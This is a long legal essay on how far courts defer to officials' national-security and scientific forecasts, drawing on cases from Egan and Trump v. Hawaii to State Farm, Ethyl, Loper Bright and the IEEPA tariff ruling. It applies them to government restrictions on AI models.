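Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a Trident submarine base in Washington State after the Navy refused him the security clearance the job required. The Navy relied on convictions for assault and gun possession, earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and his past drinking. The Federal Circuit's *Egan v. Department of the Navy* (1986) records that Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society and had not had a problem with alcohol for more than three years, and that his supervisors vouched for him. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of the refusal. The Court said the usual presumption in favour of review "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security" (quoted in the Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*).

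So nobody outside the Navy asked whether Egan was a risk. Yet the evidence against him was not secret, and a panel could easily have read his criminal record and listened to his supervisors. The Court relied mainly on the second premise, that a clearance is a "predictive judgment" which should be left to people with expertise in protecting secrets. The Tenth Circuit repeated the passage the same year in *Hill v. Department of Air Force* (1988). In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, Fisher (2009) objects that the case was originally about what Congress had intended, but officials now cite it to support broad presidential power over security.

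*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a U.S. Supreme Court case about speech, involved a federal law that makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to a foreign group the government has designated as terrorist. An American organisation wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The government argued that even this would assist terrorism by freeing the group's resources for violence and lending it legitimacy. As evidence, it cited a finding by Congress that such groups are so tainted that no contribution to them is harmless, and a State Department official's sworn statement agreeing.

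The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. It interpreted the First Amendment for itself but gave "significant weight" to the factual conclusions of Congress and the executive, according to Justia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle", and the majority did not require even one example of lessons in peaceful advocacy leading to an attack. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent demanded specific evidence "rather than general assertion", according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The case matters for AI because the Court claimed to apply a demanding standard but still took the government's forecast largely on trust.

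In September 2017 President Trump restricted entry by nationals of eight countries, most of which he said shared too little information for American officials to identify dangerous travellers. The evidence was his proclamation, which described a worldwide review by several agencies, whose report stayed secret. Opponents pointed to his earlier statements about Muslims. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), Chief Justice John Roberts called it "questionable" whether courts could review such findings. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Lands Big Win as Supreme Court Upholds Travel Ban*, he then found them more than sufficient because the proclamation was more detailed than any earlier order under the same law.

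The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Trump v. Hawaii* explains that the majority tested the claim of religious discrimination by asking whether the policy was "plausibly related" to protecting the country and improving vetting. The majority did not ask to see the report, or whether the restrictions would prevent any attacks. The president won five to four. "We express no view on the soundness of the policy," Roberts wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Supreme Court Rules 5-4 in Favor of Trump's Travel Ban*. This standard is very easy to meet, because almost any restriction on a powerful AI model is plausibly related to preventing cyberattacks.

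The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the closest case to an AI restriction because it concerned software. A 2024 statute barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The government claimed that China could use ByteDance to collect data on the app's 170 million American users. It showed how much data the app gathered and that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state. It also filed classified evidence, which the justices did not use. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland* notes that the justices wrote about China tracking federal employees and building "dossiers of personal information for blackmail".

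The Court upheld the law unanimously, saying it owed "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress" (quoted in the ABA Journal). The challengers argued that China had not used TikTok this way, but the justices thought it enough that the government could reasonably infer that China might. They did not estimate how likely that was, or decide whether the fear of Chinese propaganda alone would have justified the law. They also stressed "the inherent narrowness of our holding". The forecast came from Congress, in a statute that both parties supported, so the case is weaker authority for deferring to an unexplained letter from an agency.

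### Two British cases

The Home Secretary decided to deport Shafiq ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion in Oldham, England, claiming that he had raised money and recruits for Islamist fighters in Kashmir. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that can hear secret evidence, reviewed both open and closed material and found the allegations unproved. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the commission had asked the wrong question, because the Home Secretary could judge the danger from the whole picture even if he could not prove every alleged act. The Lords sent the case back without deciding whether Rehman had done what the Home Secretary alleged.

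Lord Hoffmann wrote that decisions on the interests of national security "are not a matter for judicial discretion" (quoted from the later case in obiterj, 2021, *Shamima Begum loses in Supreme Court*). He had drafted his opinion before September 11, and in a postscript he added that such decisions must be made by "persons whom the people have elected and whom they can remove". Under his approach, the commission could still reject a minister's claim that had no factual basis or that no reasonable minister could have made, and it could decide for itself whether a deported man would face torture.

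Shamima Begum left London for Syria at fifteen. In February 2019 the Home Secretary revoked her British citizenship, relying on an official assessment that she had aligned herself with Islamic State and that her return would endanger national security. The Court of Appeal ordered him to let her return to take part in her appeal, reasoning that the authorities could manage the danger. The UK Supreme Court overturned that order in *R (on the application of Begum) v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2021), and Begum remained in Syria.

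The Supreme Court held that assessing security was the Home Secretary's responsibility, according to Melbourne Law School's *Regina (Begum) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The Court did not ask how dangerous Begum was, or whether close supervision would have been enough. The immigration-law service EIN reports that Lord Reed mainly criticised the Court of Appeal for preferring its own security assessment without any relevant evidence. One can agree with that criticism and still reject strong deference, because a judge's assessment of a danger should be overturned under any standard of review if it has no evidence behind it.

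### How often the government wins

Famous cases may be unrepresentative. William Eskridge and Lauren Baer, in *The Continuum of Deference* (2008), looked at all 1,014 Supreme Court cases between 1984 and 2006 in which a federal agency's reading of a statute was at issue. They coded each case for 156 factors, including what kind of deference the Court applied. Their results were:

| What the Court did | Share of cases | Agency's reading won |
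|---|---|---|
| Deferred strongly on security or foreign affairs (*Curtiss-Wright*) | 0.9% | 100% |
| Deferred to the agency on its own regulation (*Seminole Rock*) | 1.1% | 90.9% |
| Accepted a reasonable reading of an unclear statute (*Chevron*) | 8.3% | 76.2% |
| Applied an older reasonableness test (*Beth Israel*) | 4.8% | 73.5% |
| Gave weight according to persuasiveness (*Skidmore*) | 6.7% | 73.5% |
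| Drew on the agency's views without naming a doctrine | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| Did not defer | 53.6% | 66.0% |
| Applied a presumption against the agency | 6.8% | 36.2% |

The government won every case under the security doctrine, but there were only nine, or 0.9 percent of the sample. One was an asylum case about a Guatemalan who had burned buses in political protests. If the government's chance in each case had been 66 percent, its win rate without deference, it would have won all nine about 2 percent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the doctrine may not have caused the wins, since justices may invoke it when they already intend to side with the government. Connor Raso and Eskridge found in a follow-up study that individual justices deferred more often to interpretations that suited their politics.

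It is also hard to tell from an opinion which deference doctrine was at issue. In *Does the Supreme Court Really Not Apply Chevron When It Should?*, Salmanowitz and Spamann (2018) re-examined 191 cases that Eskridge and Baer had coded as ones where the Court should have applied *Chevron* but did not. In 100 of them neither side had cited *Chevron*, and in 46 neither side had argued about deference. This undermines the charge that the Court was ignoring its own precedent. The win rates do not depend on that charge, but they do depend on Eskridge and Baer's reading of the opinions.

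The choice of doctrine may matter more in lower courts, where a challenge to an AI restriction would start. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) found that agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when federal appeals courts applied *Chevron* than when they did not. However, both studies cover disputes about what a statute means and don't measure how often judges accept an official's forecast.

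### Deference that officials must earn

Robert Chesney, a professor of national security law, complained that judges usually settle these claims with clichés. His *National Security Fact Deference* (2009) argues that deference on facts depends mainly on whether it makes the answer more accurate. A judge should ask separately whether officials had better information and whether they had more expertise. Officials must then show that they actually and reliably used the advantage. For example, an agency that employs cryptographers would not get deference for their expertise if none of them saw the memo in question.

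Courts have no satellites or informants, but Chesney thinks what matters is the information a judge has when ruling. If the government hands over its file, the judge may know as much as the official did, leaving only the difference in expertise. He thinks courts should handle secrecy and delay through other rules. For example, a closed hearing can protect a source without requiring the judge to accept what the source says. He does give some weight to democratic accountability and to the courts' interest in protecting their own position.

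Turner, who admires the article, replies that part of this deference comes from the Constitution. The framers put the president in charge of diplomacy and intelligence, and on those subjects his decision stands even if a judge would have been more accurate. Turner also thinks Chesney underestimates how much context officials have. A judge might need months to absorb it, officials can never share some of it outside the executive branch, and a document that looks harmless may reveal something important to an enemy who combines it with other information. But he concedes that the case for deference weakens when fundamental constitutional rights are at stake.

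The constitutional reply does not carry over well to AI restrictions. Turner's historical sources are about negotiating with other states and keeping secrets, and he lists the regulation of foreign commerce among the powers of Congress. An order that stops a company from serving its customers regulates commerce, so officials generally need a statute behind it. His practical reply is stronger. Suppose an ally tells Washington, on condition that no court hears of it, that a hostile intelligence service has found a way to copy a laboratory's models. An order based on that tip could be sound even if it looks baseless in the file, but an official with no such tip could offer the same defense.

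More recent critics apply Chesney's question to a whole government. McCord (2025), in *Deference to the Executive*, says that courts deferred because presidents had better intelligence and many career professionals to analyse it, and that courts should no longer defer this much. Just Security makes a similar argument, citing a judge who found the president's account of conditions in Oregon "simply untethered to the facts". A group of former security officials and judges, writing in Lawfare, argue more mildly that judges have shown they can handle sensitive security questions and that undue deference carries its own risks. Chesney's version seems the most useful for a court because it concerns the process behind one decision, so a judge doesn't have to rule on whether an entire administration is trustworthy.

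### The premises applied to AI

All six court cases depended on what people or governments would do, which intelligence agencies exist to find out. Whether a model can write working malware is a different kind of question, and the people who know most about it usually work for the developer. They trained the model, ran the tests and can see how customers use it. The Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic got the technology wrong. Under Chesney's test, officials earn no deference for a claim about what a model can do unless they have tested it themselves or had someone competent do so.

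Officials know some things that developers don't. Government weapons scientists know which steps in building a nuclear device are hard, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling a company why one of its model's answers alarmed them. Intelligence officers may know who is trying to steal a model. Developers' expertise is no reason for courts to defer to them instead, because they have a lot of money at stake.

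A court could therefore defer to officials on foreign intentions but very little on capabilities. But a forecast of harm usually depends on both. If officials are certain that a hostile service would use a model but have no idea whether the model would help it, they cannot estimate how likely the harm is.

A scientific danger is also easier to check than a military one. Outside researchers can repeat a test of whether a model finds flaws in software, but nobody can rerun a conversation with an informant. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, points out that judges already rule on technical subjects such as nuclear waste, and questions why security should get a blanket exemption. A supporter of deference could answer that some test results are themselves dangerous, such as a model's working instructions for making a pathogen. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from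 the public, but the judge can still examine it.

The second premise is right that nobody can prove in advance that a catastrophe will happen. A court that insisted on proof would uphold restrictions only after the disaster, so the Lords in *Rehman* were sensible to reject that standard. But a forecast that nobody can prove may still be a bad one, and courts can fairly ask officials what theirs is based on. Prediction also improves with feedback. The Navy had granted many clearances by the time it refused Egan's, and could learn from the ones that went wrong. No official has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes, and whether officials forecast them better than other people is an empirical question.

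Accountability to voters is a reason to let the government decide how much risk the country should accept, but it does not make officials better judges of malware. It may even distort their forecasts, because an attack that follows a decision not to act can end a career, while few people will miss a product that never reached the market. Withdrawing a popular model is different because millions of users notice at once. Even then, voters need to know what officials decided and why in order to hold them accountable, and the Commerce Department told them little in June. Foreign users cannot hold officials accountable in this way because they cannot vote in American elections.

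Speed matters most in the first days. A restriction normally stays in force while a court considers it, so a slow court does not endanger anyone unless the judge suspends the measure. Judges therefore have reason to be cautious about granting interim relief, and the D.C. Circuit's refusal in April is consistent with that caution. The need for speed is a much weaker reason to defer in a final judgment several months later, when officials have had time to assemble their evidence.

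The theory of emergencies also assumes that emergencies end. Vermeule, in *Holmes on emergencies*, describes a pattern in which courts first defer to a claim of emergency and later reassert themselves. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld emergency rent control in Washington in 1921, and in 1924 he sent a case about the same controls back to a lower court to find out whether the emergency still existed. With AI there may be no obvious end, because each new generation of models can bring the danger back. Judges who wait for the emergency to pass before examining official claims closely could wait indefinitely. Holmes's approach would let officials act on little evidence at first but require them to show later that the danger persists.

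## The view that courts should test the reasoning and leave the conclusion

Under reasoned-decision review, a judge checks how officials arrived at a forecast without deciding whether the forecast is right. If the reasoning is sound, she upholds the restriction even if she would have chosen differently; otherwise, she normally sends the decision back. American courts review most agency decisions outside the security field this way. Supporters think this approach suits disputed science, because a judge who cannot estimate the chance of a cyberattack can often tell when an official has ignored a test result.

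### What the official must do

Most of the work falls on the agency before anyone sues. An agency making a general rule has to do roughly the following:

1. publish its proposal and the data behind it;
2. invite comments and answer the significant ones;
3. consider the important aspects of the problem, including obvious alternatives;
4. explain how the evidence led to its choice, and why contrary evidence did not change its mind.

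The D.C. Bar credits Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit with developing much of agencies' duty to disclose data and answer comments. An order aimed at one company usually involves fewer steps than a rule, and the Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign-affairs rules from the comment process. A judge reviewing an AI restriction may therefore have a much smaller record than the judges in the cases below, but she can still ask for an explanation.

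Government lawyers cannot fill gaps in that explanation with new reasons. Suppose the ministry in the invented case withdrew the model because of the hospital test, and the test turns out to be flawed. Its lawyers cannot defend the order by arguing that the model also writes convincing scam emails. The legislature gave the decision to the minister, and he never decided that scam emails justified a withdrawal. He can still decide that now, if he is willing to defend it.

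### Airbags and seatbelts

Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, set out the test that Judge Lin later applied to the Pentagon. The case concerned a 1977 rule requiring carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect passengers without any action on their part. The highway safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It had assumed that 60 percent of new cars would get airbags. But by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of them, and owners could detach most of those belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use and that the cost of about $1 billion was unreasonable. It scrapped the rule, and insurers sued.

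All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had erred on airbags. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious response was to require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. Its explanation did not discuss that option. The lawyers defending the decision raised problems with airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash, but the justices refused to consider these objections because NHTSA had not relied on them.

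The Court split five to four on the automatic belts. Surveys showed that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA objected that the cars in the surveys would not start with the belt undone, and that their buyers were not typical. White accepted this because judging how far a study generalises is the agency's job. But NHTSA had overlooked inertia. A driver has to reach for a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone unhooks it. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists wore belts some of the time, so the rule might have turned many of them into regular users. White held that officials may act on serious uncertainty, but they cannot just recite the words "substantial uncertainty" and must explain the evidence they have and, usually, why they acted before looking for more.

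Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought the explanation about seatbelts was adequate, though "by no means a model". Judges can easily agree that an answer is missing, but even on a subject as familiar as seatbelts they can disagree about whether a weak answer is good enough, which is much closer to asking whether it is correct.

The Court sent the matter back without ordering anyone to install airbags. In 1984 the Department of Transportation issued a new rule phasing in automatic protection unless enough states made seatbelt use compulsory.

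White also held that the same standard applies whether officials add a safety rule or remove one. On that principle, an agency must explain lifting an AI restriction just as it must explain imposing one. Commerce did both within three weeks in the summer of 2026, but the requirement did not apply because export controls are exempt.

### Acting before proof

The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) concerned leaded petrol. Congress had allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Nobody disputed that large amounts of lead are poisonous or that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air, but the parties disagreed about how much of the lead in people's bodies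 came from the air rather than from food or old paint. The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

The full court upheld the rules by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town it never hits, so the EPA could act on a significant risk before anyone proved harm. Officials could draw conclusions from incomplete data and suspected connections, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

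No single study settled the matter, so Wright looked at how the EPA had combined several. The EPA calculated that an adult who absorbs 60 micrograms of lead a day will reach 40 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, the level it treated as a warning sign. Diet supplies 20 to 30 micrograms a day, and the air in parts of several large cities could supply the rest. In one experiment, volunteer prisoners breathed heavily leaded air for 18 weeks, and their average blood lead level rose from about 20 to 37. In another experiment, researchers fed a man food containing a lead isotope they could trace, and found that 28 percent of the lead in his blood came from the air, close to the 29 percent that the EPA's calculation had predicted.

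The manufacturers relied on a study of seven cities that found no link between lead in a city's air and lead in its residents' blood. The EPA replied that diets differ between cities, and that within a city, people in the centre had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs. Wright asked whether the EPA had considered the opposing studies and had a rational reason for giving them less weight, without deciding which side was right. He said that the same record, over 10,000 pages long, might also have supported a decision not to regulate.

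A forecast about an AI system will probably also have to combine several weak pieces of evidence, such as laboratory tests, records of attempted misuse and a calculation of possible losses. A judge can check whether these are independent, because three official reports based on the same testing exercise count as only one piece of evidence.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, pointed out that scientists elsewhere in the government had rejected the EPA's case. The White House science office found no correlation between lead in the air and lead in blood at ordinary levels. The health department saw "no firm evidence" of harm to the general public. The EPA issued its final health report on the same day as the rules, without a formal comment period, although drafts had circulated. Courts can use Wilkey's complaint in AI cases, because a judge needs little technical knowledge to notice that the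 government's own experts objected and to ask where the agency answered them.

Later research supported the EPA. American health officials now flag a child's blood lead at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, less than a tenth of the 1973 warning level. If the court had insisted on proof, lead would have stayed in petrol for longer.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

Judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal both voted to uphold the lead rules, and they agreed that an earlier panel, which had struck the rules down, had gone too far in weighing the studies for itself. They disagreed about how a judge should handle large amounts of technical evidence.

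Bazelon thought review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. Judges with opposing views would each find a plausible but simplistic reason to prefer one study over another. He wanted courts to insist on procedures that exposed an agency's reasoning to scientists and the public, who were better able to find mistakes. A court could still call a scientific decision irrational, but the less it understood the decision, the more reluctant it should be to do so.

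Leventhal replied that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. He argued that judges learn technical subjects for patent cases, and could learn enough to follow an agency's reasoning without deciding the technical dispute themselves. Approving a decision they did not understand would be "a charade". He concluded that courts should show restraint but not abdicate their role.

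In 1978 the Supreme Court largely ended Bazelon's approach. It held in *Vermont Yankee*, a nuclear licensing case, that courts generally cannot impose procedures, such as cross-examination of experts, that the statute does not require. The requirements Leventhal had developed on data and comments survived.

Leventhal seems to have the better argument. Suppose a developer objects that government testers supplied its model with passwords that no real attacker would have. If the agency answers that it ran the test 400 times, the judge has to understand the test well enough to see that repeating it doesn't address the objection. A judge who checked only the procedure would see that the agency had responded and miss the problem.

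But Bazelon was right that outside experts find more errors than judges do. His method depends on officials publishing their data. When officials keep the tests of an AI model secret, outside scientists cannot examine them, so the judge has to do more of the checking.

### How large a risk must be

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. High doses of benzene cause leukaemia, but OSHA had not found that ten parts per million did. Its policy was to presume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe, and to set the limit as low as the industry could manage.

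Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, since people accept some risk when they drive or breathe city air. OSHA first had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk and that a new rule would reduce it. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, he wrote, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal might well justify action.

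OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not", but the harm itself could be unlikely. An agency that was 60 percent sure that workers faced at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of death would meet the test. Stevens also allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

Stevens's two examples differ by a factor of a million, and the benzene estimate fell between them. The industry's witness estimated at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about one death per 2,000 workers, or half the risk in Stevens's second example. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant, but it declined to rely on the estimate and said it had to choose the most protective level in any case.

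Only three justices supported the passage with the two examples. The requirement to find a significant risk came from the wording of a workplace-safety statute, so a court could not simply apply it to an AI restriction under a different law. The examples also concern the danger to one person, so they don't help a court assess a small chance of killing many people at once. The case still illustrates a mistake officials could make with AI, which is to treat the lack of proof that a model is safe as evidence that it is dangerous enough to restrict.

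### Nuclear waste that would never leak

Three years later the Court was much more lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must consider environmental effects when it licenses a reactor. To avoid arguing about waste in every case, it adopted a table of standard values. Licensing boards had to assume that long-lived waste, once sealed in an underground salt repository, would release nothing. Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quoted one description of this assumption as a single figure in a deliberately cautious table, and another as a claim that the waste would not affect humanity for at least 250,000 years.

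The Commission admitted that a geological fault, a meteor or human digging might let water in. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, its side described one possible event as happening once every 25 billion years. That figure is hard to take at face value, because the chance that the geologists had made a mistake was surely much larger.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1983) upheld the assumption for a unanimous Court and gave three reasons. The Commission had used it for a limited purpose, not to choose a site or a storage method. Other figures in the table exaggerated the harm, since the Commission assumed that all the radioactive gases would escape before anyone sealed the repository. And the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

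Lawyers remember the case for its remark about the frontiers of science, but Elliott (2021) argues that judges wrongly turned this casual statement into a doctrine, and that they are sometimes tempted by rules that excuse them from hard work. O'Connor's opinion supports him. The parties disagreed about whether the Commission could keep the remaining uncertainty out of individual licensing decisions, and nobody seriously challenged the prediction that storage would probably succeed. O'Connor also checked first that the Commission had disclosed the uncertainties and explained why they would not change a licensing decision. The case therefore gives little support to an official who doesn't explain a forecast about AI.

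### Policy presented as science

Lawyers often call this treatment of agency science "super deference", as The Volokh Conspiracy notes. Meazell (2011), in *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review*, objects that it lets agencies hide policy choices behind science. In the lead case, for example, the EPA could use chemistry to learn what lead does to the body at various levels, but its choice of 40 micrograms as a warning sign also depended on how cautious it wanted to be. The EPA openly called the choice "prudent". If it had presented 40 micrograms as a scientific finding, a court applying super deference might have asked no further questions.

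The same thing can happen when a ministry announces that a model has crossed a "critical capability threshold". Testers can measure how often the model breaks into a network, but somebody else chose the success rate that counts as critical. Meazell wants judges to translate the science into terms that the public can follow. That should help, since a judge who has to explain in plain words why a test result justifies a withdrawal will probably notice that the threshold was chosen rather than measured.

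Writing later as Emily Hammond, she defended close review of agencies' reasoning in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (2024). She argued that courts should not let *Loper Bright*, the ruling that ended *Chevron* deference, weaken their engagement with agency expertise.

Super deference may be less common than its name suggests. According to *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (2015), the belief that courts defer most on science is "crumbling" under closer examination, and Meazell herself gave up looking for a descriptive pattern in the cases. This is also a problem for supporters of close review, because if the cases have no pattern, officials cannot know how much explanation will be enough.

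The main objection to close review is that it makes agencies slow and defensive, partly because of that uncertainty. Administrative lawyers call this "ossification". If an agency fears losing in court, it commissions extra studies, answers trivial comments at length and may stop making rules. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who wrote a history of NHTSA, blamed the courts for pushing it away from safety rules and towards recalls of defective cars. The EPA finished the lead rules when it did only because a court had set a deadline, and they still took almost three years and three health reports, in which time a frontier AI model could become obsolete.

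Officials can most easily avoid judicial review of AI restrictions by making an informal request, like the one that limited the release of GPT-5.6. If courts demand too much of formal restrictions, officials may impose fewer of them and rely more on private pressure. That would be worse, because they don't have to explain private pressure at all.

The objection applies less to the duty to explain than to the rest of the procedure, because much of the delay comes from proposals and comment periods, which an urgent order can often skip. A sound explanation can also be short. Lin found the Pentagon's record on Anthropic thin because it lacked evidence of likely sabotage, and extra pages would not have fixed that. Length is also becoming a poor sign of care, since a language model can now draft a fluent reply to every comment in an afternoon. Judges will have to look for evidence that is harder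 to produce on demand, such as original test results or a dated objection from the agency's own staff.

### What agencies do when a case comes back

Reasoned-decision review can lead agencies to change their decisions, not just give better reasons for them. *To the Chevron Station* (1990), Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's study of federal appeals-court decisions, found that after a court sent a case back, the challengers eventually won major changes about 40 percent of the time.

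This is a substantial share for a remedy that leaves the agency free to reach the same result. Still, most challengers who won in court did not get a major change. The figure does not measure whether the new decisions were better. The sample also covered agency decisions of all kinds, few of which resembled a forecast of catastrophe. A company whose product is off the market may also run out of money before the agency decides again.

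Schuck and Elliott also found that appeals courts upheld agencies in about 71 percent of cases shortly before *Chevron* and about 81 percent in the year after it. The timing suggests that the Supreme Court's instructions affected results, though other things may also have changed. *Deference Realities* (2026), a much larger study of agency litigation since 1875, still describes the relationship between deference law and agencies' success in court as unclear.

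### Seven County and after

The Supreme Court moved towards deference again in May 2025. Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) summarises the dispute over an 88-mile railway in Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin. Environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the federal Surface Transportation Board had not properly studied the effects of the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The D.C. Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision by eight votes to none.

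Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five justices that the central principle of review in such cases "can be stated in a word: Deference", according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025). He also repeated O'Connor's instruction that courts be most deferential towards predictive and scientific judgments. Even when an agency's study is flawed, the court need not always cancel the project while the agency fixes the study, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

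Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Petersen, Hill and colleagues (2025), at the law firm Holland & Knight, think the ruling may have lasting effects on environmental reviews. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, thought it followed "inexorably from our precedent". The law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to disagree about how much changed, too.

The case concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not tell them what to decide. The challengers wanted more study of a project the agency had approved. A developer fighting an AI restriction instead wants to know why the government has stopped it from doing something. Kavanaugh's language about predictions is still broad enough for government lawyers to quote.

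It would help officials most against complaints about remote effects, such as that a withdrawal will eventually push researchers to move abroad. It should help less if the developer shows that three rivals already offer equally capable models. Officials then have to explain how withdrawing one model reduces the danger, which is as central to their decision as airbags were to NHTSA's.

Closer review remains available alongside *Seven County*. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution plan because the EPA had probably failed to answer an objection about what would happen if some states dropped out. Lin applied White's formula against the Pentagon in August 2026, more than a year after Kavanaugh's opinion. A judge reviewing an AI restriction can therefore find Supreme Court support for either approach. *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025) notes that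 some scholars call the standards for this kind of review indeterminate, while others would call them flexible. The difference probably matters little to a developer deciding whether to sue or an official deciding how much to write down.

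## The view that courts should reach their own judgment on law and rights

On this view, judges may defer to an official forecast, but they decide for themselves what a statute permits and what a constitution forbids, however grave the danger. A carefully reasoned order can still be illegal. If Congress never gave the Commerce Department power over the use of AI models, a thorough study of cyberattacks does not give the department that power.

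In the invented case of the withdrawn model, a judge could accept the ministry's one-in-fifty chance of an attack on the payment system. She would still decide, without deferring to the ministry, whether a foreigner's use of a website is an "export". Expertise in malware gives officials no advantage over her on that question. They also have a stake in the answer, because a broad reading gives them more power.

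### What *Loper Bright* left to agencies

The leading American authority is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal fisheries agency had required herring boat owners to pay up to $710 a day for the observers it placed on board. The statute let the agency require observers but was unclear about who should pay. The Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule *Chevron*, under which courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law", and held that judges must use their own judgment even when a statute is ambiguous.

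Congress can still give an agency discretion by letting it define a term, or by using a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge decides how far that discretion extends and, within those limits, asks only whether the agency reasoned properly. An agency's reading of a law can also persuade the judge, especially if it rests on facts the agency knows well.

Section 4817, one of the two powers Commerce cited in June, shows how a judge might defer to the executive on some questions in a case and decide others herself. Congress largely left it to the executive to identify technologies that are "essential to national security". But the judge would decide whether letting someone use a model counts as an export, because that question concerns the limits of the power.

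However, the exemption for export controls covers the provision that Roberts relied on, so challengers can seek only ultra vires review. Anyone who wants courts to use their own judgment on export law probably needs Congress to remove the exemption.

The limits of *Loper Bright* are also unsettled in criminal sentencing. In a case about whether trial judges must defer to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, Justice Neil Gorsuch worried about blowing a "pretty big hole" in the rejection of deference, but his colleagues seemed less concerned, according to Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*

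### The emergency tariffs

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs to deal with both. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the power to regulate imports under the act does not include a power to impose tariffs.

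The Court did not ask whether the emergencies were real. The government maintained that no court could review the declarations, and Roberts decided the case without resolving that claim. He disclaimed any "special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". He did not need to judge how dangerous the drug trade was to find that none of the nine verbs in the statute covers raising revenue, or to note that no earlier president had used the Act for tariffs.

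Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear words from Congress before they find a power of vast economic or political significance in a statute. The Court had already used it to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans. Roberts refused the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Jackson had also written the 1948 opinion that supplied most of the case for strong deference. Roberts added that dozens of emergencies under the Act remain in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

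Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Three other justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The three dissenters rejected the doctrine's use in the case, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued for a foreign affairs exception. Roberts's answer on foreign affairs relied on the Constitution giving the tariff power to Congress alone, and he did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers. The ruling is therefore firm authority for reading an emergency statute without deference, but much weaker authority for requiring especially clear wording in a dispute about exports.

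### Old statutes and AI models

A developer fighting an order like the June letter could use much of Roberts's reasoning. Commerce had never used export law this way, the order cut off millions of customers, and the statutory language was general. Mark and Scher expect the major questions doctrine to block a licensing agency for AI unless Congress passes a new law. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed on a Lawfare podcast why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting before release.

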